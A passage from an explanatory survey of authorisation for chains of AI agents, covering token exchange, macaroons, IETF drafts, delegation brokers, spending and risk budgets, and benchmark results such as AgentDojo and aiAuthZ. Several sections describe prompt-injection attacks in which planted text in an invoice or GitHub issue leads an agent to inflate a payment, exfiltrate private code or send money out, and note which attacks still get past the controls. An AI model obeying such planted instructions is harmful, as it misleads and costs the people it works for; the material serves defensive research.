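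A service cannot work out the missing limits from the token either. The standard uses the entries inside `act` only to identify the actors, so they leave out other details, such as expiry times. It also doesn't require each actor to sign its own step. Another entry, `may_act`, is more useful for enforcement because it applies before the hand-over. Dana's token can name the planning agent as allowed to act for her, and the authorisation server can refuse an exchange by any other program.

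Every agent that handles a token can leak it. Binding the token to a key with DPoP reduces this risk, but the signature on each request does not cover its body, a limitation Silverlock's design had to allow for. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* also leaves the query out of the signature. The query is the part of a web address after the question mark, where some services put account numbers or search terms.

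The IETF deliberately left the body and most headers out of the signature to keep DPoP simple to use, and notes that ordinary encryption often protects them in transit. Encryption doesn't help when the sub-agent writes the wrong payee, because its software will sign the request. Developers may add fields to the signature, such as a fingerprint of the body. The fingerprint would prove that the sub-agent's software sent this payee, but not that Dana wanted to pay it.

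### Narrowing a macaroon

With token exchange, a server issues the narrower token. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues described in 2014, are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting a server. Each macaroon contains a list of restrictions and a code that protects the list. A function called HMAC produces the code from a key and some text, and nobody can compute the code without the key.

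1. The finance system creates a macaroon for Dana with the identifier m. It uses a secret key k to compute s₀ = HMAC(k, m).
2. Dana's application adds the restriction "supplier = X" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = X"). It gives the planning agent the macaroon with s₁ in place of s₀.
3. The planning agent adds "operation = read" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read"). It gives the sub-agent the longer list with s₂.
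4. When the sub-agent asks to read an invoice, the finance system starts from k and recomputes the codes. If the last one matches s₂, it checks whether the request satisfies both restrictions.

The sub-agent cannot remove "operation = read" because it would then have to present s₁, which it cannot derive from s₂. It can add more restrictions, for instance before passing the macaroon to a third agent.

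Whoever checks a macaroon needs the key k, and anyone with k can create new macaroons. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) gives this as a reason to look for another format. The problem is small if the finance system checks only its own macaroons, but larger if several companies must check the same chain. A plain macaroon also works for anyone who copies it, and its restrictions don't show who added them.

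### The IETF drafts

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 would add this kind of narrowing to OAuth. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless a new version replaces them, and none of these is a standard yet.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may give them. The planning agent could derive a token for the sub-agent offline, with the same rights or fewer, within limits on the token's lifetime and the length of the chain. Any enforcement point with the original issuer's verification key could check the whole chain. The 15 June version is an individual submission with no recorded IETF consensus, and it expires on 17 December 2026.

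On the OAuth mailing list, Niyikiza explained that agents now receive authority for a whole session or workflow and carry it unchanged to every tool and sub-agent. Neil (2026) replied that issuing a narrower token does not cancel the wider one. As far as Neil could tell, only the last token in the chain required proof of a key, so an agent that saw a parent token might replay it. The macaroon above avoids this weakness because the planning agent never reveals s₁ to the sub-agent.

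*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei draft dated 24 July, ties every token to its holder's key. The authorisation server binds the first token to the planning agent's key, and the planning agent uses that key to sign a narrower token bound to the sub-agent's key. A sub-agent that copied the parent token could not use it without the planning agent's key. Asor's draft builds its chain from ordinary OAuth tokens and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's. In the September version of *Agent Delegation Chain*, the enforcement point checks that no step added rights or extended the expiry time.

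Other drafts focus on recording the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the path of a delegation, some of which disclose only part of it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifiable list of hand-overs, though its March version was set to expire on 18 September. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single way to write the `act` entry in different kinds of token. A reliable record would help an investigator, but a service would still need to know what each agent in the chain was allowed to do.

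AAuth is a more ambitious proposal from Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes separate tokens for agents, resources and authorisation, and a way for authorisation servers in different organisations to work together. Agents must prove that they hold a key when they use these tokens. A copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms also lists "missions" and chained calls across several hops, and presents AAuth as a complement to OAuth. Hardt replaced the first draft, from April, with a new series and published another version in August, so a company that builds on AAuth now should expect changes.

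### Composite principals in the five-plane architecture

The compound principals of 1992 represented a program acting for a user. The five-plane architecture extends this to chains of delegation of any length. Its composite principal lists each member of the chain with an identifier, the rights it held when it delegated, the time of the hand-over and an expiry limit. The sub-agent's effective rights are those that appear, unexpired, in every entry on the list.

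Whoever delegates a task signs that step, so a sub-agent would need someone else's key to remove the planning agent from the list. The system treats any delegation that widens rights as malformed and rejects it before applying any other policy. A right may expire earlier for the sub-agent than for the planning agent, but not later.

The author, Krti Tallam, built the decision engine and tested it with simulated agents and services. The paper supports its main claims to very different degrees:

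| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Effective rights equal the intersection along the chain | correct for all 5,000 random chains of up to six steps |
| Nobody can widen rights by delegating | the engine rejected all 5,000 attempts |
| Decisions take little time | averages of about 5 to 15 microseconds |
| Investigators can detect a deleted log record | 88.2% of 2,000 deletions; all of them with a separate record of the log's latest entry |
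| The architecture blocks seven types of attack | argued from worked cases; the engine replayed a few |
| The architecture works with live agents and real infrastructure | not tested |

The first two results show that a program computed set intersections correctly, which is unsurprising. The 88.2% figure is weak evidence about real logs. Without the separate record, the engine missed deletions of the last entry, because nothing later in the log refers to it. If the tests pick an entry at random, a log with eight or nine entries would give about that figure, and a longer log would give a higher one.

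The untested part may be the hardest to build, because Tallam wants checks at seven points in an agent's work, including when it forms a plan, and few existing agent programs let outside software intervene at that stage. A company could still use the composite principal to check the tool call, which every such program exposes, and that check alone would prevent the sub-agent from changing the bank details.

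### The gap analysis

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask what existing tools do when an attacker fully controls the model's output. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' access. They derive eight requirements for a safe delegation chain from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent.

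They then checked the default settings of three popular toolkits for building agents, and MCP's authorisation rules, against the eight requirements. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected CrewAI's and AutoGen's code, and read the MCP specification. The three toolkits met none of the requirements. MCP, which relies on OAuth, fully met only the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met some others. It had no mechanism for narrowing rights at each hand-over.

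Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that leaving authorisation to the developer does not make a toolkit defective. But developers often leave it out too. They cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers tested had at least one flaw.

No standard met every requirement either. These are their ratings for the three discussed above:

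| Requirement | Token exchange | DPoP | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person's grant | yes | no | yes |
| Only narrow rights at each hand-over | partly | no | yes |
| Make stolen tokens useless elsewhere | no | yes | partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | yes | no | partly |
| Replace keys automatically | no | no | no |
| Revoke authority promptly | no | no | partly |
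| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | partly | no | no |
| Decide outside the model | no | no | yes |

These ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute. The first "yes" for macaroons seems generous, because the restrictions do not identify the agents that added them. The paper's two tables are also inconsistent about MCP. One rates key replacement and revocation as partly covered and logging as not covered, while the other reverses all three ratings. The broad finding doesn't depend on the disputed ratings, since no standard comes close to meeting all eight requirements.

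Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines that combines the missing pieces. At each hand-over, the broker issues a new short-lived token with narrower rights, tied to the receiving agent's workload identity. It also checks every tool call. In their tests, it blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. As they expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could still use a stolen token.

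In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, but all 8,100 with an ordinary shared token. The comparison illustrates the value of narrow rights, but the setup determined both numbers because the shared token permitted every action and the broker permitted only the small task assigned in each scenario. Nobody has yet tested the broker with a live model or connected it to the toolkits, and other researchers cannot repeat the tests because the code is not public.

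### Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds the session's history to the rights that pass down the chain. An agent's scope consists of the resources, types of action and classes of data it is permitted, plus forbidden combinations of actions. At each hand-over, software outside the model checks the three kinds of permission and keeps only those that the receiving agent's role also allows. It also merges the forbidden combinations, so a sub-agent keeps every existing prohibition and may gain more.

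Suppose Dana's company does not allow the same session to both read confidential data and send messages outside the company. If the sub-agent reads a confidential contract, the system will stop the planning agent from emailing a supplier, even if each agent stays within its own permissions. A sub-agent also starts with its parent's spending already counted against the budget, so passing work on does not reset the total.

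Before each action, the system checks six conditions:

- the agent has a verified place in the chain;
- the action fits the scope, the session's history and the budget;
- the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy;
- someone has approved the action if its likely impact is high;
- the system can record the action;
- the action fits the task that the initiator declared at the start.

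If any condition fails, the system normally refuses the call, though a company can choose to log actions outside the declared task instead of blocking them.

Muruaga tested the system on three public collections of attacks. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), Muruaga assumed that the model obeys the attacker and measured only whether the system stops the resulting tool call. AgentDojo runs a live model on office, banking, travel and chat tasks, and there Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the model's first legitimate one.

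| Attacks | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 544 data thefts | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, 510 direct harms | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, 200 disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB, 200 stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, other manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

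Blocking data theft depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. It also depends on classifying tools correctly. The stealthy attacks that succeeded on ASB used two types of export tool that were labelled in the test as writing data rather than sending it out. Muruaga wrote separate classifications and restrictions for each AgentDojo domain, so a company with unfamiliar tools might not match these results at first.

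The system also stopped some legitimate work. Over 949 combinations of a user task and an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. When the system refused all such actions, completion fell most for banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

These three collections test attacks on a single agent, so they provide little evidence about hand-overs. To test hand-overs, Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. Of these scenarios, 23 should pass and 76 should fail, and the system decided all 99 as expected. That is reasonable evidence that the program follows its rules, but Muruaga wrote the rules and the program as well as the scenarios.

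### Revocation in a running chain

Suppose Dana loses access to X's invoices at 9:04 while the sub-agent is reading them. The sub-agent's token expires at 9:06 and the planning agent's at 9:10. Cancelling only the sub-agent's token achieves little if the planning agent can derive another. Cancelling the planning agent's token stops both agents only if the finance system checks the status of every token in the chain.

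Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can do this because every call passes through it, and in their tests it refused a token derived from a revoked one. A service that checks tokens offline can't learn that a token has been revoked unless it also consults an up-to-date list. Asor's draft provides for such status lists. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a July draft (Sweeney, 2026), proposes revocation that spreads down the chain in real time. These lookups reduce the independence that makes offline tokens attractive. None of the nine standards that Dantuluri and Sundi rated fully met the revocation requirement, though five partly met it.

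The five-plane architecture is riskier because it judges a delegation by the rights each member held when it delegated, and deliberately ignores rights gained or lost since. The sub-agent keeps the right that Dana has just lost until that right expires. Tallam relies on short lifetimes and repeated renewal to limit the damage. As in a single job, a live check of current rights would prevent this.

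Cancelling rights high in the chain may also interrupt otherwise unaffected sub-agents halfway through their work. The five-plane architecture would pair each action with one that reverses it, so the company could restore the earlier state. But Tallam concedes that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed, and would require the policy to explicitly permit them.

### Narrow rights and the wrong goal

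Attenuation limits the rights passed down a chain but doesn't check the information that comes back, so even a correctly attenuated chain can do something Dana never asked for. Suppose the sub-agent may only read X's invoices and report back, and one invoice contains text that makes the sub-agent report €1,900 instead of €1,500. The sub-agent hasn't exceeded its rights, but the planning agent then uses its own right to pay X and sends the wrong amount.

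Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks only whether a call fits the rights it has granted, so it can stop misuse outside the task but not within it. Their claim that it blocks confused deputies is therefore too strong, because they define a confused deputy as an agent whose permission somebody uses for an unintended purpose, and that can happen within the task. Their more modest formal goal is that a hijacked agent must not exceed the authority it received.

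Muruaga explicitly leaves harmful actions within an agent's scope to other defences. Most of the InjecAgent attacks that aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action. On AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded despite the system, and 12 of them created calendar events during tasks that allowed the agent to write data. The declared task described types of action rather than the particular event the user wanted, so the system could not use it to distinguish the attacker's event from the user's.

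It can help to limit the arguments that an agent gives to a tool. Niyikiza's draft would let a token set these limits, so Dana's application could allow a payment only to X and only for the €1,500 on the purchase order. That works because the company already knows the right amount. If Dana asked the agents to choose the best supplier instead, nobody could name the right one in the token beforehand. The rights would have to cover several suppliers, including whichever one an attacker wanted the agents to choose.

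## What do separate budgets add to separate rights?

Even precise rights apply to only one call at a time, so the three-principal model also uses budgets to limit what a principal's calls add up to. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identified limits on such totals as one of the two main remaining gaps.

All three sets of rights in Dana's case allow the agent to pay X €1,900 on an inflated invoice. Suppose that when the agent makes this call, the job has €2,000 left, Dana has €1,200 left for the day, and the agent has €30,000 left for the day across everyone it works for. The payment must fit all three budgets, so the largest amount that can pass is

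min(2,000, 1,200, 30,000) = €1,200

and the enforcement point refuses the payment because of Dana's budget.

However, the enforcement point refused the payment because it exceeded the remaining budget, not because the invoice was wrong. It would also have refused the correct amount, €1,500. If Dana had spent less that morning and still had €2,000, the inflated payment would have gone through. A budget limits how much money a deceived agent can lose, but it doesn't stop dishonest payments that fall within the limit.

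A budget check also depends on earlier calls, so the same payment may pass at 9:00 and fail at 15:00 even though nobody's rights have changed. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) therefore put the budget check in a separate step, after the policy and risk checks.

### What each budget protects

The job's budget limits the damage from one mistake or one planted instruction, even when the agent splits a large payment into small ones that look ordinary.

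Dana's budget limits the total that jobs can spend in her name. Without it, twenty jobs could each spend €2,000 without exceeding their own limits, for a total of €40,000. This could happen if Dana set up a schedule badly or somebody took over her account.

The agent's own budget limits how much it can spend when a fault affects all its users. If the agent serves 200 people with €1,200 a day each, a bad software update could make it spend €240,000 in a day without exceeding anyone's personal budget, but the agent's own budget stops it at €30,000.

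In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a similar failure. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in total. A price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. With limits only on single orders and on each agent's rate of ordering, the company's exposure exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents, exposure reached 48 times that amount. A shared budget kept exposure within $250,000 in all 300 runs with fifty agents. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, all of it got past the individual limits, but only $459,000 got past the shared budget.

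The 48-fold result follows mostly from adding agents while holding the tolerance fixed. The simulation also assumes that agents make the same choice at the same time, but Mohammadi found some evidence for this assumption in recorded runs from AgentDojo. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same external action.

### Reserving before the call and settling after it

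The enforcement point often doesn't know exactly what a call will cost. Suppose X has billed one item in dollars, and the bank will fix the exchange rate only when it makes the payment. The accounting then works as follows:

1. The enforcement point estimates the most the call could cost, here €620.
2. It checks that all three budgets have €620 free and reserves that amount in each. If any budget has too little, it changes none of them and refuses the call.
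3. It makes the payment, and the bank charges €590.
4. It records €590 as spent in each budget and releases the other €30.

| | Job | Dana | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | €2,000 | €1,200 | €30,000 |
| After reserving €620 | €1,380 | €580 | €29,380 |
| After settling at €590 | €1,410 | €610 | €29,410 |

The system has to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step, because another call could otherwise use the same money in between. Mohammadi's design does this for nested budgets, where an agent's budget sits inside a workflow's and the workflow's sits inside the company's. The budgets of the three principals overlap instead. Dana may use several agents, and the invoice agent serves many people, so neither budget contains the other and the job draws on both. The indivisible step is harder to build if different departments keep these budgets in different systems.

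The calculation takes very little time. Mohammadi measured 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm across three budgets held in a single machine's memory. The system must also write every change to disk if a budget has to survive a crash, and it must coordinate budgets that are on separate machines.

Reservation limits spending only if the estimate is a maximum. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) found that a cautious estimate of the cost of running language models reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Having the model's provider count the input first reduced this to about 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Estimates can also be too low, because some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which providers charge for but the usual output limit doesn't cover.

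### Ten sub-agents and one balance

Suppose Dana's job has €2,000 left in its budget and divides its work among ten sub-agents. The software checks the job's balance before each payment but deducts the money only afterwards. If all ten sub-agents try to pay out €2,000 at the same time, each check correctly finds €2,000 available and, leaving aside the other two budgets, every payment goes through. Together they spend €20,000, and the job's balance falls to minus €18,000.

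Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents that each made one call to a real language model. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), and the cautious designs reserved 31.

| Method | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, deduct afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Reserve from a shared balance | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Split the budget in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
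| Split a larger budget in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The first method overspent in all 30 runs and the others in none. The runs were nearly identical, so 30 of them provide little more evidence than one, and Khan wrote the faulty code to show the problem. But the fault also occurs in practice. Khan's catalogue of public reports about agent costs contains 11 entries with this pattern, though Khan searched for such failures, so the catalogue can't show how common the pattern is.

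The safe methods also waste some of the budget. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but two reservations of 31 did not fit. An equal split left each sub-agent with 20, which was too little for any of them to start.

If a parent splits its budget, the shares it gives away must come out of its own balance. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, enforces this for tokens, tool calls and dollars. It also prevents a parent with a limit from creating a child without one. An early version accepted negative shares, so a parent with €2,000 could give a child minus €500 and end up with €2,500. The next version fixed this.

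### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

Suppose the software sends a €600 payment to the bank and crashes before the bank replies. If it releases the reservation when it restarts, the job may spend the same €600 twice. If it resends the payment, X may receive it twice.

Agent libOS, whose admission rule includes a budget term, records each intended call before sending it. Zhang distinguishes three situations after a crash:

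- If there is no record of an intended call, the software never sent one and has nothing to charge.
- If there is a record but the software can establish that it never sent the call, it cancels the call and releases the reservation.
- If it may have sent the call, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the call. Unless it has a better measurement, it charges the full reservation.

For Dana's payment, this means treating the €600 as spent until the bank provides evidence that it wasn't, and a missing reply doesn't count. Agent libOS's budgets measure things like calls, data and computing time rather than money, but the rule suits payments well.

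The rule conflicts with one of Mohammadi's suggestions, to let old reservations expire when a budget runs low. Expiry would be reasonable for a call the software never sent, but it would free the €600 even though the bank may already have paid it out.

### Meters and space banks in KeyKOS

The idea of giving each program a limited supply of resources is much older than AI agents. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, describes a capability-based operating system that had been in production use since 1983. Norman Hardy, who told the story of the Tymshare compiler, was a co-author.

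In KeyKOS, a program could hold capabilities for resources. It needed a meter with time left on it to use the processor, and a capability for a space bank to obtain storage. The system therefore used the same mechanism for quotas as for access to files.

KeyKOS meters formed a tree with a single meter at the top. The mailing-list discussion *Questions about KeyKOS* includes a recollection of how they worked. Each unit of time a program used came off the program's own meter and every meter above it. If any of them reached zero, KeyKOS suspended the program and called another program, a meter keeper, to deal with it.

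In KeyKOS, a child meter could show more time than its parent had, whereas in Concordat a child's share leaves the parent's balance at once. If Dana's job splits €2,000 equally among ten sub-agents, each gets €200, and one with a €300 invoice has to stop even if the others have money to spare. Under the KeyKOS arrangement, the job could let each sub-agent spend up to €500. Every payment would also reduce the job's own balance, so the total would stay within €2,000, but four sub-agents could spend all of it before the others started. An equal split leaves more money unused but guarantees each sub-agent its share.

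### Risk budgets for people

The risk of letting somebody read a file has no obvious unit, unlike money or processor time. Parkinson and colleagues trace attempts to budget for risk back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON proposed giving people with access to classified material a new supply of risk tokens each year. One token represented the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day, and riskier access would require more tokens. Anyone who needed more than their yearly supply would have to ask a manager.

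Later schemes allowed some requests, refused others, and charged this price for those in between. In fuzzy multi-level security (2007), a request slightly beyond a person's normal limits used up some of their risk allowance, while a request far beyond them failed. A 2008 proposal added a market in which employees could buy tokens. A 2010 proposal charged only for exceptional access and punished people who used up their budgets.

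The most complete version was budget-aware role-based access control, which Farzad Salim and colleagues developed in 2012 and 2013. Users paid for each permission they used and paid more for powerful roles, so they had a reason to choose weaker ones. Going beyond their normal roles multiplied the price, which became infinite if separation of duty forbade the combination. Users who spent too quickly could expect an audit.

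Salim and colleagues worried that people would tire of these decisions, or would spend the rest of a budget just before it expired. They also found it hard to put a price on every task. Parkinson and colleagues think agents reduce the first two problems, since software can compare prices without getting tired and a budget can refill continuously. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter agents, so the system has to enforce the limit itself.

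### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues' own proposal, elastic least privilege, gives an agent few rights at first and charges it for holding more. It has four main parts:

- The **baseline** is the set of rights the agent always has, at no cost.
- The **envelope** is the widest set of rights it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- The **ceiling** forbids certain operations and combinations, whatever the agent is willing to pay.
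- A **lease** is a temporary grant of one additional right, which the system withdraws when the time is up.

Each additional right draws on the agent's budget for every minute the agent holds it, even if the agent doesn't use it. A right to read has a weight of 1, a right to write 3 and a right to administer 9. More powerful rights also have shorter leases, with a maximum of 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

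The system then multiplies the weights by a number that rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. The example in the proposal forbids any session that combines untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. Proximity is the share of these three properties that the session already has, and the multiplier is

1 / (1 − proximity)

| Properties in the session | Proximity | Multiplier |
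|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | none, because the system refuses the request |

A session keeps its properties after a lease ends, because the model may still have the sensitive data in its context. Frequent requests, including refused ones, make later requests use more of the budget. This increase fades over time.

The language model can see the prices and give up a right early to save money. The limits don't depend on it doing so, because separate software issues the credentials and withdraws all additional rights when the budget reaches zero.

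### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the proposal with the coding assistant from their GitHub example. The assistant's budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The baseline lets it read the public issues of two repositories, so the session already has one property, untrusted input.

The first task is to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so holding both rights costs (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The assistant reads for six minutes, requests the right to write, and gives up both rights after another six. The second request carries a small surcharge, which raises the price to 14 units a minute, so the total is

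6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

Holding both rights for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units of the budget. Most of the saving comes from releasing the rights early. An assistant that requested both at the start and released them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units.

In the second task, the assistant summarises issues in the other repository and follows an instruction in one of them to collect the user's private code and publish it.

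1. It requests access to one private repository a minute. The session now has untrusted input and sensitive data, so the multiplier is 3. With the growing surcharge, the total price rises from 3.5 units a minute for one repository to 49.3 for eight.
2. After four minutes, it tries to open a pull request on the public repository. This would add the third property, so the ceiling blocks it.
3. After eight minutes, the budget can't support a ninth repository. The system collects this request and the 21 that follow into one question for the owner, who sees an agent asking for 22 private repositories in order to summarise some issues.
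4. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories.
5. It tries another pull request, which the ceiling blocks again because the session has already handled private data.

The ceiling prevents the leak in this example. The budget only limits how much private code the assistant can read, and eight repositories is still a lot. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers how much authority an agent holds and for how long, not how much harm it does. A disclosure can take seconds, so they recommend using the ceiling or a separate approval for anything the owner can't undo.

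The budget belongs to the owner's chain of credentials, and any sub-agents share it. It therefore doesn't set separate limits for the user, the agent and the job, though a company could add them.

The example is a short simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues chose its numbers to make the behaviour visible. They haven't tested the proposal with a working agent, and they say it is an open question whether language models will respond to the prices. Two studies give reason to doubt that they will. Parkinson and colleagues cite one, covering 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time. In the other, *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to predict how much of a budget they still needed, and found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between an agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget. Even after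 training, the agents' predicted ranges contained the right answer at most 47% of the time. The budgets in *BAGEN* covered computation and the costs of actions rather than access rights, but a model that misjudges those budgets may well misjudge a budget for access rights too.

### Arbitrary prices, blocked work and drained budgets

Parkinson and colleagues admit that the weights 1, 3 and 9 are arbitrary, but argue that the order matters more than the exact values and that services such as GitHub already rank operations from reading to administration. Their limit on authority also holds for any positive weights, but it is measured in the same arbitrary units, so an owner can't use it to work out how much they could lose.

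Prices matter more when a budget is supposed to limit losses. In Mohammadi's simulation, charging half the proper price for each purchase led the company to exceed its tolerance in 32% of runs, without the budget showing a problem. Charging four times the proper price let through only 5% of the purchases by value. Setting prices too high is the safer mistake because people notice when their work stops. Dana's payments largely avoid the problem, since a €1,500 payment uses €1,500 of the budget, but a budget for reading payroll would not avoid it.

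A tight budget also stops legitimate work, as it would have stopped Dana's correct payment of €1,500. In the simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the routine purchases before the price alert, but only 14% of the rush that followed. Routine purchases then had to wait until the budget refilled. When a person could approve up to 50 exceptions in each period, purchasing after the rush recovered to 93%, but recorded risk rose by $75,000. Exceptions bring back the problem of people approving nearly everything, although one question about 22 repositories is easier to judge than 22 separate prompts.

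Refilling the budget helps honest users but also attackers who are willing to wait. When Mohammadi spread an attack over three periods, a budget that reset each period let through 72% of it. The job should therefore have a single budget that never refills, even if Dana's resets every morning.

An attacker can also use up a budget on purpose. Parkinson and colleagues call this a threat to availability, not to safety, and point out that an unexpectedly empty budget is a warning sign. The disruption may still be serious, for example if a company can't pay its staff on time. Separate budgets limit it. In one of Mohammadi's tests, a rogue workflow sharing a single budget reduced another workflow's output to 48%. Capping each workflow at 60% of the shared budget raised that output to 89%.

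This depends on how the company sets the limits. Dana's job had €2,000 left when she had only €1,200, so a planted instruction in that job could have spent her €1,200 and stopped all her other payments for the day. A €300 limit on the job would have capped that spending at a quarter of what she had left, but it would also have stopped the job from paying X's correct invoice.

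## How well do these controls contain a deceived agent in tests?

Much of the evidence on budgets comes from simulations in which the researchers decided how the agents would behave. Other studies give a working language model a task, plant instructions in the text it reads and count how often the attacker succeeds. Most such studies of access controls use the AgentDojo benchmark.

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

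*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings in which an assistant might work. Each has its own tools, ordinary tasks that a user might request and goals that an attacker might have. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

| Setting | Tools | User's tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
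| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The test works as follows:

1. The software inserts the attacker's instructions somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the file with the bill.
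2. The agent works on the user's request and chooses its own tool calls.
3. A conventional program inspects the agent's answer and the simulated accounts, and decides whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether the attacker got the money. A language model could not reliably judge this, because the planted text might deceive it too.

The test produces two main scores. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, measured with and without attacks. Attack success is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that did nothing would have a perfect attack success score of 0%, but its utility would also be 0%.

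Attack success depends heavily on the details. When the planted text addressed both the user and GPT-4o by name, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases, but using the wrong name for the user reduced this to 23.2%. A 0% success rate is therefore weak evidence that a control works unless the same attack succeeded on the same model without it. The set of cases has grown since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations.

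### A signed message from the user

AgentDojo's agent works for one user and can call every tool in its setting. A test of user identity needs at least two people with different rights, as in Kodathala's tests of aiAuthZ, a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls. If Dana's company used it, her request would go through these steps:

1. Dana's software signs her message with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The signature covers her identifier, the session, a fingerprint of the text, the time and a number that works only once.
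2. The gateway checks the signature. It rejects the message if the time is more than five minutes off or if it has seen the number before, so an attacker can't resend an old message.
3. The first valid message binds the session to Dana, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session.
4. To call a tool, the agent must give the identifier of Dana's latest valid message. The gateway looks up her role, then checks whether that role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable and whether the call would exceed a rate limit.

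The keys and the policy are on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for it. An invoice may include a claim that Dana's manager has approved a payment, but the claim cannot change whose role the gateway looks up.

For the main test, Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents with access to email, chat, files and a command shell. Each model faced each attack five times, and one dangerous call in the five runs counted as a failure. Fourteen models completed the test without the gateway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused the fewest attacks (38%), Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused half, and Fable 5 refused all of them. A fifteenth model, Qwen3 Max, faced only four of the attacks and refused one.

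With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models. The set-up guaranteed this result, because Kodathala reserved the dangerous tools for owners and gave the caller a different role. Kodathala acknowledges that the result is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that the models varied widely without the gateway. The gateway took no more than 0.03 milliseconds to make its decision.

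Nine incidents from *Agents of Chaos* show more clearly what user identity adds. The full policy blocked all nine, a policy that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four, and a design based on delegation tokens blocked none. In the five incidents that only the full policy blocked, somebody without the owner's rights tried to use a tool that the owner also needed, such as the command shell. A policy that didn't check who was asking would have to allow the tool for everybody or for nobody.

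Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the two rival designs instead of running their original code. The delegation design's score of zero is also a little unfair, because its designers expect people to combine it with a separate policy for arguments. When six live models were tested on the same nine incidents, only 7 of the 54 combinations produced a dangerous call, and the gateway blocked all seven.

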